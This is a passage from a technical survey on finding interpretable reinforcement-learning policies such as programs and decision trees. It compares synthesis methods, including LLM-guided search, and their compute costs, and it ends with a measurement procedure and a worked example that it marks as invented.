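4. List programs of similar structure, shorter ones first. Tune their constants and keep the program whose actions are closest to the network's.
5. Drive a lap with this program, and return to step 3 unless the reward has stopped improving.

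The method tunes the constants with Bayesian optimisation, which uses past trials to estimate how the score depends on their values and to choose which values to try next. Each round needs only about two laps in the simulator because the method compares programs on recorded data.

The table gives lap times in seconds on two tracks. A dash means that twelve hours of searching produced no program that could finish the race.

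| Driver | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 54.3 | 109.7 |
| Program from the full method | 61.6 | 158.9 |
| Program without if-statements | 61.6 | 165.1 |
| Program found without a network to imitate | 127.1 | – |
| Program found without step 3 | – | – |
| Program found without the sketch | – | – |

The program was 13% slower than the network on the easier track and 45% slower on the harder one, though the search may have missed a faster program in the language. If-statements saved only six seconds on Aalborg and almost nothing on the other track, so they could be left out with little loss of speed. The programs also finished on four new tracks, while the network crashed on all four.

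### Training the structure with gradients

Qiu and Zhu (2022), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Without Oracles*, argued that imitating a neural network limits the resulting program because networks and programs can express very different policies. They wanted to learn programs from reward alone. The obvious method, a separate reinforcement learning run for each program structure, may take millions of environment steps per run.

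Their method instead trains many structures at once. In their language, a program is either a controller C or a statement "if B then C else E", where E is another program. Wherever the grammar offers a choice, the method computes both options and mixes their outputs. Early in training, the action might be 60% from the controller alone and 40% from the if-statement. Gradient methods can adjust these percentages.

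The if-statement also has to be smooth, so it blends its branches like a question in a soft decision tree. Its output is

σ(B) · C + (1 − σ(B)) · E,

where B is a weighted sum of the inputs and σ(B), between 0 and 1, is the share of the first branch. Training alternates between improving the constants with the structure's percentages fixed and improving the percentages with the constants fixed. At the end, the method keeps the most likely option at each choice and trains the constants of the resulting program further. The whole search therefore takes one long training run and a final one, however many structures the grammar allows.

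The computation shifts to each step of the run, because the mixed program has to compute all its options. Qiu and Zhu bound the number of operations by a constant times (km)^d, where k is the number of grammar rules, m is the largest number of unfinished parts in a rule, and d is the depth. With four rules and at most three unfinished parts in each, the bound grows by a factor of 12 per level and reaches about three million times the constant at depth 6.

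In one experiment, a four-legged robot has to reach one of three goals in a cross-shaped maze. The learned program has three branches, which move the robot up (95% up and 5% left), left (95% left and 5% right), and right (87% right and 13% down). To reach a goal on the right, the robot uses the "up" branch and then the "right" branch, so it takes a curved path.

The program is short but harder to read than it looks, because each condition combines six quantities and blends the branches instead of choosing one. The basic movements are also neural networks, which Qiu and Zhu trained beforehand. Choosing a structure is simple, since programs in this language differ only in their number of branches. With a limit of six branches, trying every structure would take six training runs. Mixing structures saves more computation in languages with many structures, provided that their programs have smooth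 versions. Programs with loops often don't, because a small change can alter how many times a loop runs.

### A learned map of programs, or plain local search

*Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduces LEAPS, a system that handles loops by learning a latent space, in which similar programs lie close together. LEAPS generates 50,000 random Karel programs, none aimed at a particular task, and uses 35,000 for training. An encoder network turns each program into a list of numbers that gives its position in the latent space, and a decoder network turns positions back into programs. Training rewards the networks for reproducing both the program's text and its behaviour. To measure behaviour, LEAPS runs each program ten times, so the training set alone requires 350,000 runs.

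For a new task, LEAPS samples positions on the map, decodes them into programs and runs these. It then moves the sampling towards the positions whose programs earned the most reward, and repeats. The map does not need retraining. According to *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025), the premise is that the map is easier to search than the space of programs itself.

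Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024), in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, tested that premise with hill climbing, one of the simplest search methods. It starts with a random program and generates up to 250 variants, each made by replacing a random part of the program with random code. If a variant earns more reward, the search continues from that variant. Otherwise, it restarts with a new random program. Programs could have at most 45 symbols, the same limit as in the latent space.

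Each search could evaluate a million programs. A program's score was its average over 16 starting grids, so a search could take as many as 16 million runs. Carvalho and colleagues also searched the latent space with a stronger method, beam search, using the same budget. The table shows average returns, where 1 means the policy solved the task. The network, VIPER and LEAPS results for the first six tasks come from Trivedi and colleagues.

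| Task | Network | VIPER's tree | LEAPS | Beam search in latent space | Hill climbing on programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb stairs | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Collect markers in four corners | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Add to existing markers | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Clean a house | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
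| Harvest every cell | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DoorKey | – | – | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| OneStroke | – | – | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Seeder | – | – | 0.51 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Snake | – | – | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.65 |

VIPER's tree fails on the stair-climbing task because it can't loop. LEAPS finds a program with a loop that also works on a 100 × 100 grid without further training, while the tree and the neural networks score almost nothing there. But hill climbing does at least as well as LEAPS on every task without using a learned program space. LEAPS's search method was part of its weakness, since beam search in the same kind of learned space solved the first six tasks.

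The DoorKey task remains difficult. The robot earns 0.5 for picking up a marker, which opens a second room, and another 0.5 for reaching a goal there. Both methods that search the latent space stop at 0.5. Carvalho and colleagues checked that the space contains programs that earn more, so the search failed to find them. A program that earns 0.5 is a local maximum if no small change improves it, and hill climbing also gets stuck at local maxima.

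For a fair comparison, the same hill-climbing method was run in both spaces from 10,000 starting points. In the space of programs, a climb was always at least as likely to reach a given return as in the other space, and often much more likely. Neighbouring programs behaved about as similarly in one space as in the other, so the similarity between neighbours that LEAPS trains for was not enough to make the search easy. The return also has to rise along a path of small changes to a good program.

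A search with restarts can succeed even if most climbs fail. A million evaluations allow at least 4,000 rounds of 250 variants, enough for 400 climbs of ten rounds each. If each climb has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 98%. The number of evaluations needed therefore depends on the share of starting points from which a climb succeeds, which can't be calculated from the total number of programs.

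### Tuning constants before judging a structure

Hill climbing worked on Karel, but Verma and colleagues found that searching directly for programs with high reward was unreliable in racing. A likely reason is that Karel programs contain almost no numerical constants, except for the number of times to repeat an action. A racing program with a good structure but poor constants may crash the car, so a local search would discard that structure.

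*Scheduling That Speaks* handles this by tuning the constants of each structure before comparing structures. Its method, ProRL, assigns jobs to factory machines so that the last job finishes as early as possible. A program chooses among five existing factory rules, such as "shortest processing time first". Each condition in the program is a weighted sum of five quantities, such as the share of machines that are free. An outer search changes the program's structure at random, and for each variant an inner search tunes the weights by Bayesian optimisation. The best variant becomes the starting point for the next round, with no network guiding the search.

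The table gives results for problems with 100 jobs and 20 machines. The excess is how much longer the schedule takes than the best known one. An episode is one complete simulated schedule. The training times are averages over a wider set of problems that includes these.

| Method | Excess | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Best single rule | 7.74% | none |
| Network that chooses among the five rules, 10,000 episodes | 7.06% | 4,603 s |
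| ProRL, 100 episodes | 4.19% | 50 s |
| ProRL, 1,000 episodes | 1.77% | 166 s |
| ProRL, 10,000 episodes | 1.02% | 1,330 s |

In this case the readable policy was better than the network and took less than a third of the time to train. One reason is that the reward arrives only when the schedule is complete, which makes it hard for the network to learn which choices helped, while ProRL needs only the final result. CP-SAT, a general-purpose solver, had an excess of 3.90% after an hour on each of these large problems. But on problems with 15 jobs and 15 machines it came within 0.02%, while ProRL's excess was about 9%.

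ProRL also had a favourable starting point, because people had worked out the five rules long before. The search only had to decide when to use each one, in programs with a maximum depth of 4. Such a program can still have up to 15 conditions with six weights each, or 90 numbers, which few people could take in at once. ProRL trained a separate program for each scheduling problem, so a factory with new jobs every day might have to repeat the search.

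### Language models as proposers

A language model trained on large amounts of code can write a plausible program from a description of the task. *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* (2024) applies this idea to Karel, with LEAPS as one of the baselines. *EliteTable* (Farmer, 2026) applies it to six standard control tasks and records the cost in detail.

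EliteTable keeps a table of the ten best programs found so far. In the first generation, the language model gpt-oss-120b writes 50 programs from the task's documentation. In each later generation, it writes another 50, of which 20% are new, 40% are edits of a program in the table and 40% combine several programs from the table. Each program's score is its average return over ten episodes. If a program fails to run, the model receives the error message and can try up to five repairs. After ten generations, the search ends and EliteTable tests the best program from each generation on 100 new episodes.

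Farmer ran ten searches per task. The table shows median returns on the new episodes and Farmer's target return.

| Task | Best program, first generation | Best program, tenth generation | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 475 |
| Mountain car | −119 | −107 | −110 |
| Acrobot | −95 | −102 | −100 |
| Lunar lander | −39 | 214 | 200 |
| Two-legged walker | −39 | −8 | 300 |
| Car racing from images | 207 | 692 | 900 |

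One search tests about 500 programs in 5,000 episodes, compared with up to a million programs in the Karel experiments. It also makes about 640 calls to the language model, more than a fifth of them for repairs, and takes just under an hour on average. The median score of 214 on the lunar lander is a strong result, since the best readable trees in Marton and colleagues' experiments scored −57 and their network scored 241. But Farmer set no limit on program size, and notes that being able to inspect the code doesn't make it interpretable to people.

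On acrobot, the best program's score rose during the search, but its return on new episodes fell in six of the ten searches. Using only ten episodes to score each program may have led the search to select programs that happened to suit those ten. More episodes per program would reduce this risk but increase the computation in proportion.

In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Bhat, Mohsin and Aali (2026) report a much larger bill for a related problem. Their programs don't control an MDP directly. They guide a language model through customer-service tasks, such as repairing a phone connection, or check its actions. A large model wrote 37 basic operations from recordings of another model solving similar tasks, and a third model extracted 125 rules. The search then combined operations and rules so as to minimise

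f = |P| + 100 d,

where |P| is the number of rules in the program and d measures how far its actions depart from the recorded ones and from the required outcome. Adding a rule therefore has to lower d by more than 0.01 to be worthwhile.

For the phone tasks, the search scored only 32 programs, but this took 257,557 calls to a small language model and 1.159 billion tokens (word fragments that the model reads or writes), or about 8,000 calls and 36 million tokens per program. Scoring takes this much computation because every basic operation in a program is a call to the model, and a single task needs about 100 of them. Over all three kinds of task, scoring accounted for almost all the recorded computation, using 1.87 billion tokens, while extracting the rules took 16 calls and about 334,000 tokens.

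### Whether prior knowledge removes the hardness

The hardness theorems still apply to searches that use a language model. If a search calls a model of fixed size a polynomial number of times and tests each program in polynomial time, it is a randomized polynomial-time algorithm, so the theorem of Koch and colleagues on learning small trees applies to it. Unless RP = NP, the search will fail in some environments to find a good small policy that exists.

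A model can change the order in which a search tries programs. If each proposal independently has probability p of being a good program, the search needs 1/p proposals on average. If only one of the 16 million trees of depth 2 counted earlier is good, choosing trees at random takes 16 million attempts on average, while a model that proposes this tree once in 500 attempts needs 500. But probabilities add up to 1, so for any one prompt, at most 500 programs can each have a probability of 1/500 or more. The model helps this much only if its training and the task description make the good tree one of those few hundred programs.

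Farmer's cart-pole results suggest that this can happen. All ten searches found a program with a perfect score among the first 50 proposals, before the model had received any feedback on earlier programs. If one proposal in 50 were perfect on average, all ten searches would succeed only about 1% of the time, so the true rate was probably higher. However, cart-pole is an easy task. VIPER balanced the pole in a shorter version of the task using a decision tree with a single question, and random search might also find such a policy quickly. Farmer didn't compare EliteTable with a search that ignores earlier results, but lists that comparison among the next steps.

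The other tasks show that familiarity isn't enough. The two-legged walker is a well-known benchmark, and the prompt explained its sensors, motors and rewards in detail, yet no search came close to the target. On the lunar lander, new programs in later generations scored a median of −361 during the search, compared with 68 for edits and 81 for combinations. Simulator feedback seems to have mattered a lot there, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect because edits and combinations start from programs that already score well.

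Bhat and colleagues come closer to separating the model's general knowledge from other information. On the phone tasks, one language model succeeded 47.4% of the time without a program and 68.4% with a handwritten one. When another model improved that program using only its own knowledge and the test results, the rate rose to 75.4%. When it also had the recordings and the basic operations derived from them, the rate reached 94.4%. General knowledge therefore supplied a smaller part of the gain than examples of the task. Those examples came from a pretrained model, so the compute needed to produce them includes some of that model's training.

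Someone using an existing model only needs to count the computation for calls to it, because the pretraining is already done. The total computation behind a readable policy also includes the pretraining, even though it is spread over many tasks. The same distinction applies to the map in LEAPS, the trained network in the racing experiments, and the scheduling rules and sketches that took people years of experience to develop.

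| Method | What it needs before the search | Size of one search |
|---|---|---|
| Neurally directed program search | A trained network and a sketch | Up to 12 hours |
| Qiu and Zhu | A smooth language and, in the maze, trained movements | One long training run and a final one |
| LEAPS | A map trained on 35,000 random programs | Repeated sampling from the map |
| Hill climbing on Karel | A grammar with probabilities for its rules | Up to a million programs |
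| ProRL | Five scheduling rules and five measured quantities | 100 to 10,000 episodes |
| EliteTable | A language model and the task's documentation | 500 programs and about 640 model calls |
| Bhat and colleagues, phone tasks | Three large models and recorded solutions | 32 programs and 257,557 model calls |

Published results on standard tasks may understate the computation a language model would need on a new task. Farmer acknowledges that the model's training data may have included descriptions or solutions of these tasks. Bhat and colleagues kept the test tasks out of their training set, but both sets used the same tools and company policies. A user with an unusual machine can check for this effect by changing the rules of a familiar task, for example by reversing a control or altering how a sensor works, and describing the new rules in the prompt. If the search then needs many more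 proposals to reach the same return, its earlier speed depended on familiarity with the task, and an estimate of the computation needed based on the published results would be too low.

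## Measuring what more interpretability costs

Few of the experiments on readable policies vary the size limit and the amount of compute separately. Someone setting a compute budget needs to know how much more compute it takes to reach the same return with a smaller policy.

### The quantity to measure

Let C(v, k) be the least computation a method needs to find a policy with size at most k and return at least v. We measure the effect of the size limit by dividing C(v, k) by the computation needed to reach v with no limit. For example, a ratio of 3 at seven questions means that finding a decision tree with at most seven questions takes three times as much computation as finding a policy of any size that reaches the same return. If no policy of size at most k reaches v, the ratio is infinite.

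Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, measured neural networks in a similar way. They defined a policy's "intrinsic performance" as the least compute needed to train a network of any size in a given family to the same return, averaged over random seeds. They used compute as the scale because the same loss of return can correspond to a large or a small difference in compute. In the video game StarPilot, for example, an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10, but not much more to score 15 or 20. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that intrinsic performance can't predict how well an agent with a larger compute budget will perform, because compute is itself the scale.

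A tree with three questions also satisfies a limit of seven. Loosening the limit therefore can't raise C(v, k), as long as the user may run the method with a stricter limit than necessary. Exact solvers usually finished sooner at smaller depths, but this is compatible with the result because they were looking for the best tree of each depth, and the best tree of depth 1 may earn far less than v. A tight limit can shorten a search and still make a particular return take more computation to reach, or make it unreachable. When the return is held fixed, the trade-off that Glanois and colleagues expect holds by definition, and only its size remains to be measured.

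Many methods succeed in only some of their runs. If a run uses an amount of compute c and succeeds with probability p, the average compute per success is c/p.

### What a plot of return against size leaves out

Researchers often plot each policy's return against its size. The return also depends on how much computation went into finding the policy, which the plot does not show.

*Scheduling That Speaks* reports results for one program size limit at several training budgets. On scheduling problems with 15 jobs and 15 machines, a random program of depth at most 4 produced schedules 31.1% longer than the best known. The excess fell to 13.6% after 100 training episodes, 10.9% after 1,000 and 9.1% after 10,000. A plot of return against size would have a single point for depth 4, and its height would depend on when the researchers stopped training. The results also show that reaching an excess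 of 11% takes at most 1,000 episodes, and reaching 9.2% takes at most 10,000. They don't show how much training a smaller program would need to do as well, because the depth limit stayed at 4.

The unit used to measure computation also matters. On this family of problems, doubling the budget from 100 to 200 episodes added less than a second to training time.

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, start with large copies of trained networks and remove branches step by step. Their most successful method removes the least visited nodes in batches and runs the smaller tree in the simulator. If the return falls too far, it splits the batch in half and tries again. On a lunar landing task with continuous controls, it produced these trees, among others:

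| Leaves | Return (± spread) |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 ± 149.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 ± 164.4 |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 ± 157.2 |

The tree with 32 leaves did better than the one with 126. Someone who will accept up to 126 leaves can use the smaller tree, so the return available at each size limit is the highest return of any tree within that limit. Where a larger tree did worse than a smaller one, its point on the plot understates the available return.

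The difference could also be noise. If the spreads are standard deviations across episodes, each tree needs about 67 episodes for the 43-point gap to be twice its standard error. Choosing the highest of many noisy averages also favours trees that scored well by chance, so the chosen tree needs to be tested again on new episodes. All these episodes add to the computation. Ringer and Tokic call the evaluations computationally expensive, and remove nodes in batches to run fewer of them.

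Their starting trees also show that the size of the tree a method produces is only an upper limit on the size the task requires. Each tree could grow to 1,024 leaves, and the one for cart-pole grew far larger than necessary. Pruning later cut a cart-pole tree from eight leaves to six without loss.

### Nodes, depth, bytes and seconds

The tradeoff for more interpretability also depends on how one measures a policy's size. For a single kind of policy, depth or node count is usually enough. Ringer and Tokic count leaves, but note that a larger tree with easily understood variables may be easier to read than a smaller one.

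Node counts don't work for comparing different kinds of policy. The workshop's linear rule, "service if wear, plus 2 for model A, is at least 4", has no nodes. Program length in bytes and the time to compute one action can be measured for any policy. The length corresponds to reading the whole policy, and the time corresponds to working out one decision by hand.

Running time depends on software as well as on the policy. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared the speed of trees written in Python with that of networks running in PyTorch, a library for neural networks, so part of any difference comes from the library. A library may also perform thousands of multiplications in one fast call, which would make a network look simpler than it is for a person working through it by hand.

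*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* deals with this by "unfolding" every policy into plain Python before measuring it. A linear rule with four variables becomes one line with four multiplications, and a network becomes a long series of such lines. For the workshop network with 4,482 parameters, the weights alone would take about 36,000 characters at eight characters each, while the two-question tree fits on one line. Unfolding suits policies that always perform the same kind of calculation. It suits a program that repeats an action until it reaches a wall less well, because the loop has no fixed length and writing out its repetitions would make a short program look long.

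Some researchers have measured human effort directly instead of using bytes and seconds as proxies. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), researchers timed 30 people with training in reinforcement learning as they worked out which action a decision tree would choose in the game Ms. Pac-Man. This is close to the definition of simulatability, but the study used only one game and one kind of model, so it can't rank trees against other policies. In the 2024 work on Python trees, 19 machine learning practitioners judged policies for Pong from several methods. This covers more kinds of policy, but someone may rate a policy as clear and still predict its actions wrongly.

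### How hard it is to answer questions about a policy

A person who reads a policy usually wants to answer questions about it, such as why it serviced the machine today. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proposed comparing kinds of model by the complexity of answering such questions. The models it considers take yes/no inputs and give a yes/no output.

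| Question about a decision | Decision tree | Linear rule | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs reverse it? | In P | In P | NP-complete |
| Do these particular inputs settle it, whatever the others are? | In P | In P | coNP-complete |
| Do some k inputs settle it? | NP-complete | In P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many settings of the others give "yes"? | In P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

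A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a proof that an algorithm can check quickly. Here the proof is one setting of the other inputs that changes the decision. #P contains the problems of counting the solutions to NP problems.

In the workshop, knowing "model A" and "wear at least 2" is enough to determine that the policy's action is to service. Checking this in a tree means following every branch that agrees with the known answers and seeing whether all the leaves reached give the same action. This takes no longer than reading the whole tree. In a network with 30 unknown yes-or-no inputs, the obvious method is to try all of the roughly one billion combinations, and no known method is fast for every network.

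The table supports the common view that trees and linear rules are more interpretable than networks, but it doesn't rank trees against linear rules. Finding the shortest explanation is hard for trees and easy for linear rules, and the reverse is true of counting. The path a tree follows to a decision always explains that decision, but a much shorter explanation may exist, and finding the shortest is NP-hard. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) applies the same approach to questions about a model's overall logic as well as its individual decisions.

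This measure can't serve as the limit k because it compares whole classes in the worst case, and a tree with three questions belongs to the same class as a tree with three thousand. One can instead measure how long a solver takes to verify a property of a particular policy, as *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* does. That paper cites Barceló and colleagues for the claim that verification time grows exponentially with a network's number of parameters. Barceló and colleagues prove only that the time isn't polynomial in the worst case, assuming P ≠ NP.

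### Forty thousand copies and one unsolved game

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* applied these measures to about 40,000 policies copied from trained networks. About 35,000 were for classic control tasks such as cart-pole, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games. For the Atari games, the copies received the positions of objects on the screen instead of the pixels. The copies were linear rules, ordinary decision trees, "oblique" trees whose tests combine several variables, and small neural networks. Each run had a four-hour limit.

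No policy class offered the best combination of return and simplicity on every task. Simpler policies sometimes earned higher returns than more complicated ones. The measures of bytes and time led to conclusions similar to those of earlier studies with people, which is some support for using them when such a study would be too expensive.

None of the simple policies solved the game Seaquest, whose states have 180 dimensions. The paper says this supports the claim that finding interpretable policies is NP-hard. But NP-hardness concerns how the computation needed for a search grows, and the experiment didn't vary that computation. It fitted trees with the default settings of CART, a greedy algorithm that is fast on every dataset. A greedy algorithm can fail on a problem that an exact one would solve in minutes, and it can also fail because no simple policy solves the game.

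At least three other explanations are consistent with this failure. Perhaps no policy of these sizes reaches the required score on Seaquest. Such a policy may exist but differ from the teacher's, so that copying the teacher leads away from it. Or CART may have missed a small tree that copies the teacher well.

The number of dimensions is also a doubtful explanation, since Breakout, another of the Atari games, has 452 and Seaquest has only 180. For some classes, more dimensions mean larger policies regardless of the algorithm. A linear rule for Seaquest has 180 weights for each action, while a tree with seven questions uses at most seven of the 180 variables. The result supports a narrower conclusion, that people who copy existing networks with standard tools and a few hours of computing should not expect a simple policy for Seaquest.

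The networks came from a public collection, so the computation reported for the copies doesn't include training the teachers. Leaving it out is reasonable for comparing copies with one another, but a user with a new task also needs computation to train a teacher.

### Mazes with shallow optimal trees

For some environments, one can prove whether a small policy exists. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) proved in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* that every maze with k box-shaped obstacles in d dimensions has an optimal tree policy of depth O(log k + 2^d). In two dimensions, the depth therefore grows at most logarithmically with the number of obstacles. They also gave an efficient algorithm that builds the tree.

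In two dimensions, the algorithm extends the sides of every obstacle into lines across the whole maze and adds a horizontal and a vertical line through the goal. At least one shortest route goes from the start to a crossing of two lines, and then from crossing to crossing until it reaches the goal. An ordinary shortest-path algorithm finds the distance from each crossing to the goal. The tree first finds which rectangle formed by the lines contains the agent, halving the possibilities with each question. It then compares the routes through the rectangle's corners and takes the shortest.

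With 1,000 obstacles, there are at most 2,001 lines in each direction. The tree needs eleven questions per direction to locate the agent and a few more to choose the corner, but it also needs a branch for each of up to four million rectangles. A reader can follow one decision in about 25 questions but could not realistically read the whole tree. The theorem therefore rules out a trade-off between return and depth in these mazes, but not between return and the number of nodes. Some questions also compare distances, which combines several variables, so they are harder to read than "x ≤ 3".

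Mansour and colleagues don't claim that their tree is the shallowest possible, so their efficient algorithm doesn't conflict with the hardness of finding the smallest tree. Their theorem covers only noise in which an action sometimes fails and leaves the agent where it was, so it doesn't apply to the slippery maze of Andriushchenko and colleagues, where the robot can slide into a neighbouring cell. Mansour and colleagues say that games such as Go, chess and those on the Atari may have good interpretable policies that nobody has found yet. Seaquest, an Atari game, may be one of these.

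### A test with a known answer

Researchers can measure how often a method misses small policies by testing it on a task that has one. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026) did this with a four-cell grid in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*. An optimal policy for the grid needs only one question, whether the agent is in the left column. If it is, the agent moves right, and otherwise it moves down. They used the approach of Topin and colleagues, in which asking a question is an action and the agent sees only the answers so far.

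Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, found the one-question tree in 3% of runs. When the agent could see its position and did not have to build a tree, the same algorithm found an optimal policy in 50% of runs. The runs covered many training settings and lasted a million steps each. A user who chose a setting at random would need about 33 runs to find the tree and two to find the unrestricted policy, so the readable policy would take about 17 times as many runs with this method.

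Failed runs usually produced a tree with no questions, which always takes the same action. Kohler and colleagues traced the difficulty to the hidden state. When they replaced the grid with a classification task, in which actions don't affect the next state, the algorithms consistently found the best tree.

Trying every one-question tree would take far fewer steps. With two possible questions and four actions, there are only 32 such trees. If a tree reaches the goal from one of the four cells, it does so within three moves, so testing every tree from every cell takes fewer than 400 steps. The figure of 17 therefore reflects the training method rather than the task.

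A negative result also needs many runs when the success rate is only 3%. At that rate, ten runs would all fail 74% of the time. Even if ten runs fail, the success rate could plausibly be as high as 26%.

### A procedure

The following steps measure the price of a size limit for one task and one method.

1. Choose the measure of size, several limits, and the return v that the policy must reach. Write all policies in the same plain form if they belong to different classes.
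2. Run the method at each limit with several budgets and at least 20 seeds. Tune its settings separately for each limit, since settings that suit a large tree may not suit a small one. Hilton and colleagues found that the best learning rate can change substantially with a network's size and budget.
3. Add up all the computing: tuning, failed runs, simulator steps, evaluation, and the training of any teacher. If one teacher serves several limits, give its cost separately so that readers can see what each further copy adds.
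4. Report a run that reaches the time limit as unfinished. Suppose three runs succeed after 1, 1 and 2 hours and two stop unsuccessfully at 4 hours. The successful runs average 1.3 hours, but the five runs used 12 hours for three successes, so a success costs 4 hours.
5. Test the chosen policies on new episodes, including those that narrowly missed v.
6. Plant a small policy in the same simulator and check whether the method finds it. Repeat with larger planted policies until the method fails.

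One way to plant a policy is to draw a random tree, keep the simulator's transitions, and replace the reward with 1 when the agent takes the tree's action and 0 otherwise. No policy can get a higher total reward than the tree. Giving the total only at the end of each episode makes the test harder, as in tasks with delayed rewards. The researcher should discard trees with leaves that the agent never reaches, because a smaller tree would perform just as well.

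A planted policy is the best policy of any size in its task. The best one-question tree in the workshop, however, is a compromise that services model B unnecessarily. A method that finds planted trees may still miss such compromises. Environments small enough for an exact solver can test this harder case.

When no run reaches v, these steps help to distinguish three cases:

| Explanation | Evidence | Response |
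|---|---|---|
| No policy within the limit earns v | A proof, or an exact solver's upper bound below v | Loosen the limit or accept a lower return |
| Such a policy exists, but the search missed it | Another method finds one. Failure on planted policies of that size makes this more likely | More runs or a different method |
| The search found one, but noise hid it | A policy just below v passes a longer test | More episodes per policy |

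Large environments often have neither a proof nor an upper bound. In that case, repeated success on planted policies makes it more likely that no small policy exists, but can't prove it.

### A worked example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A water company wants a readable policy for a pumping station. A network earns 100, and the company will accept 90. The company trains trees directly in a simulator, with 20 runs at each limit. It measures cost in core-hours, where one core-hour is one processor core working for one hour. The cost in the table is the cost of a run divided by the success rate, plus the cost of tuning.

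| Limit | Tuning | One run | Runs that reached 90 | Cost | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (network) | 20 | 2 | 20 of 20 | 22 | 1 |
| 31 questions | 30 | 3 | 15 of 20 | 34 | 1.5 |
| 15 questions | 30 | 3 | 6 of 20 | 40 | 1.8 |
| 7 questions | 30 | 3 | 2 of 20 | 60 | 2.7 |
| 3 questions | 30 | 3 | 0 of 20 | more than 51 | more than 2.3 |

Comparing only the length of a single run would give a computational cost of 1.5 at every limit, but would not account for runs succeeding less often as the trees get smaller.

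At seven questions, only one run seemed to succeed at first, which put the compute needed at 90 core-hours. Two other trees scored 88 and 89 over 25 episodes, with a standard error of 4. Over 400 episodes, with a standard error of 1, they scored 92 and 86. The tree that scored 92 counts as a success, which lowers the estimate to 60 core-hours. With two successes in 20 runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%, so the compute needed could be between about 40 and 270 core-hours. The company needs more runs before it relies on this row.

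At three questions, twenty failures make a success rate above 14% unlikely, and the figure of 51 comes from that limit. The company then plants random three-question trees in the simulator, and the method finds them in 19 of 20 runs. It also builds a simplified model of the station with 2,000 states. An exact solver proves that no three-question tree earns more than 84 in this model. If the model is accurate enough, the company has to give up some return to get a tree this small, and more computing won't recover it.

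The method also finds planted trees with seven questions in 16 of 20 runs, compared with two of 20 in the real task. Something other than the number of questions therefore makes the real task's good trees hard to find. They may be compromises, unlike the random planted trees.

Finally, the company copies its network into a tree with 15 questions. This takes half a core-hour, and the tree earns 91. Including the network's training, the total is 22.5 core-hours instead of 40, so the 15-question limit multiplies the compute by just over 1 instead of 1.8.
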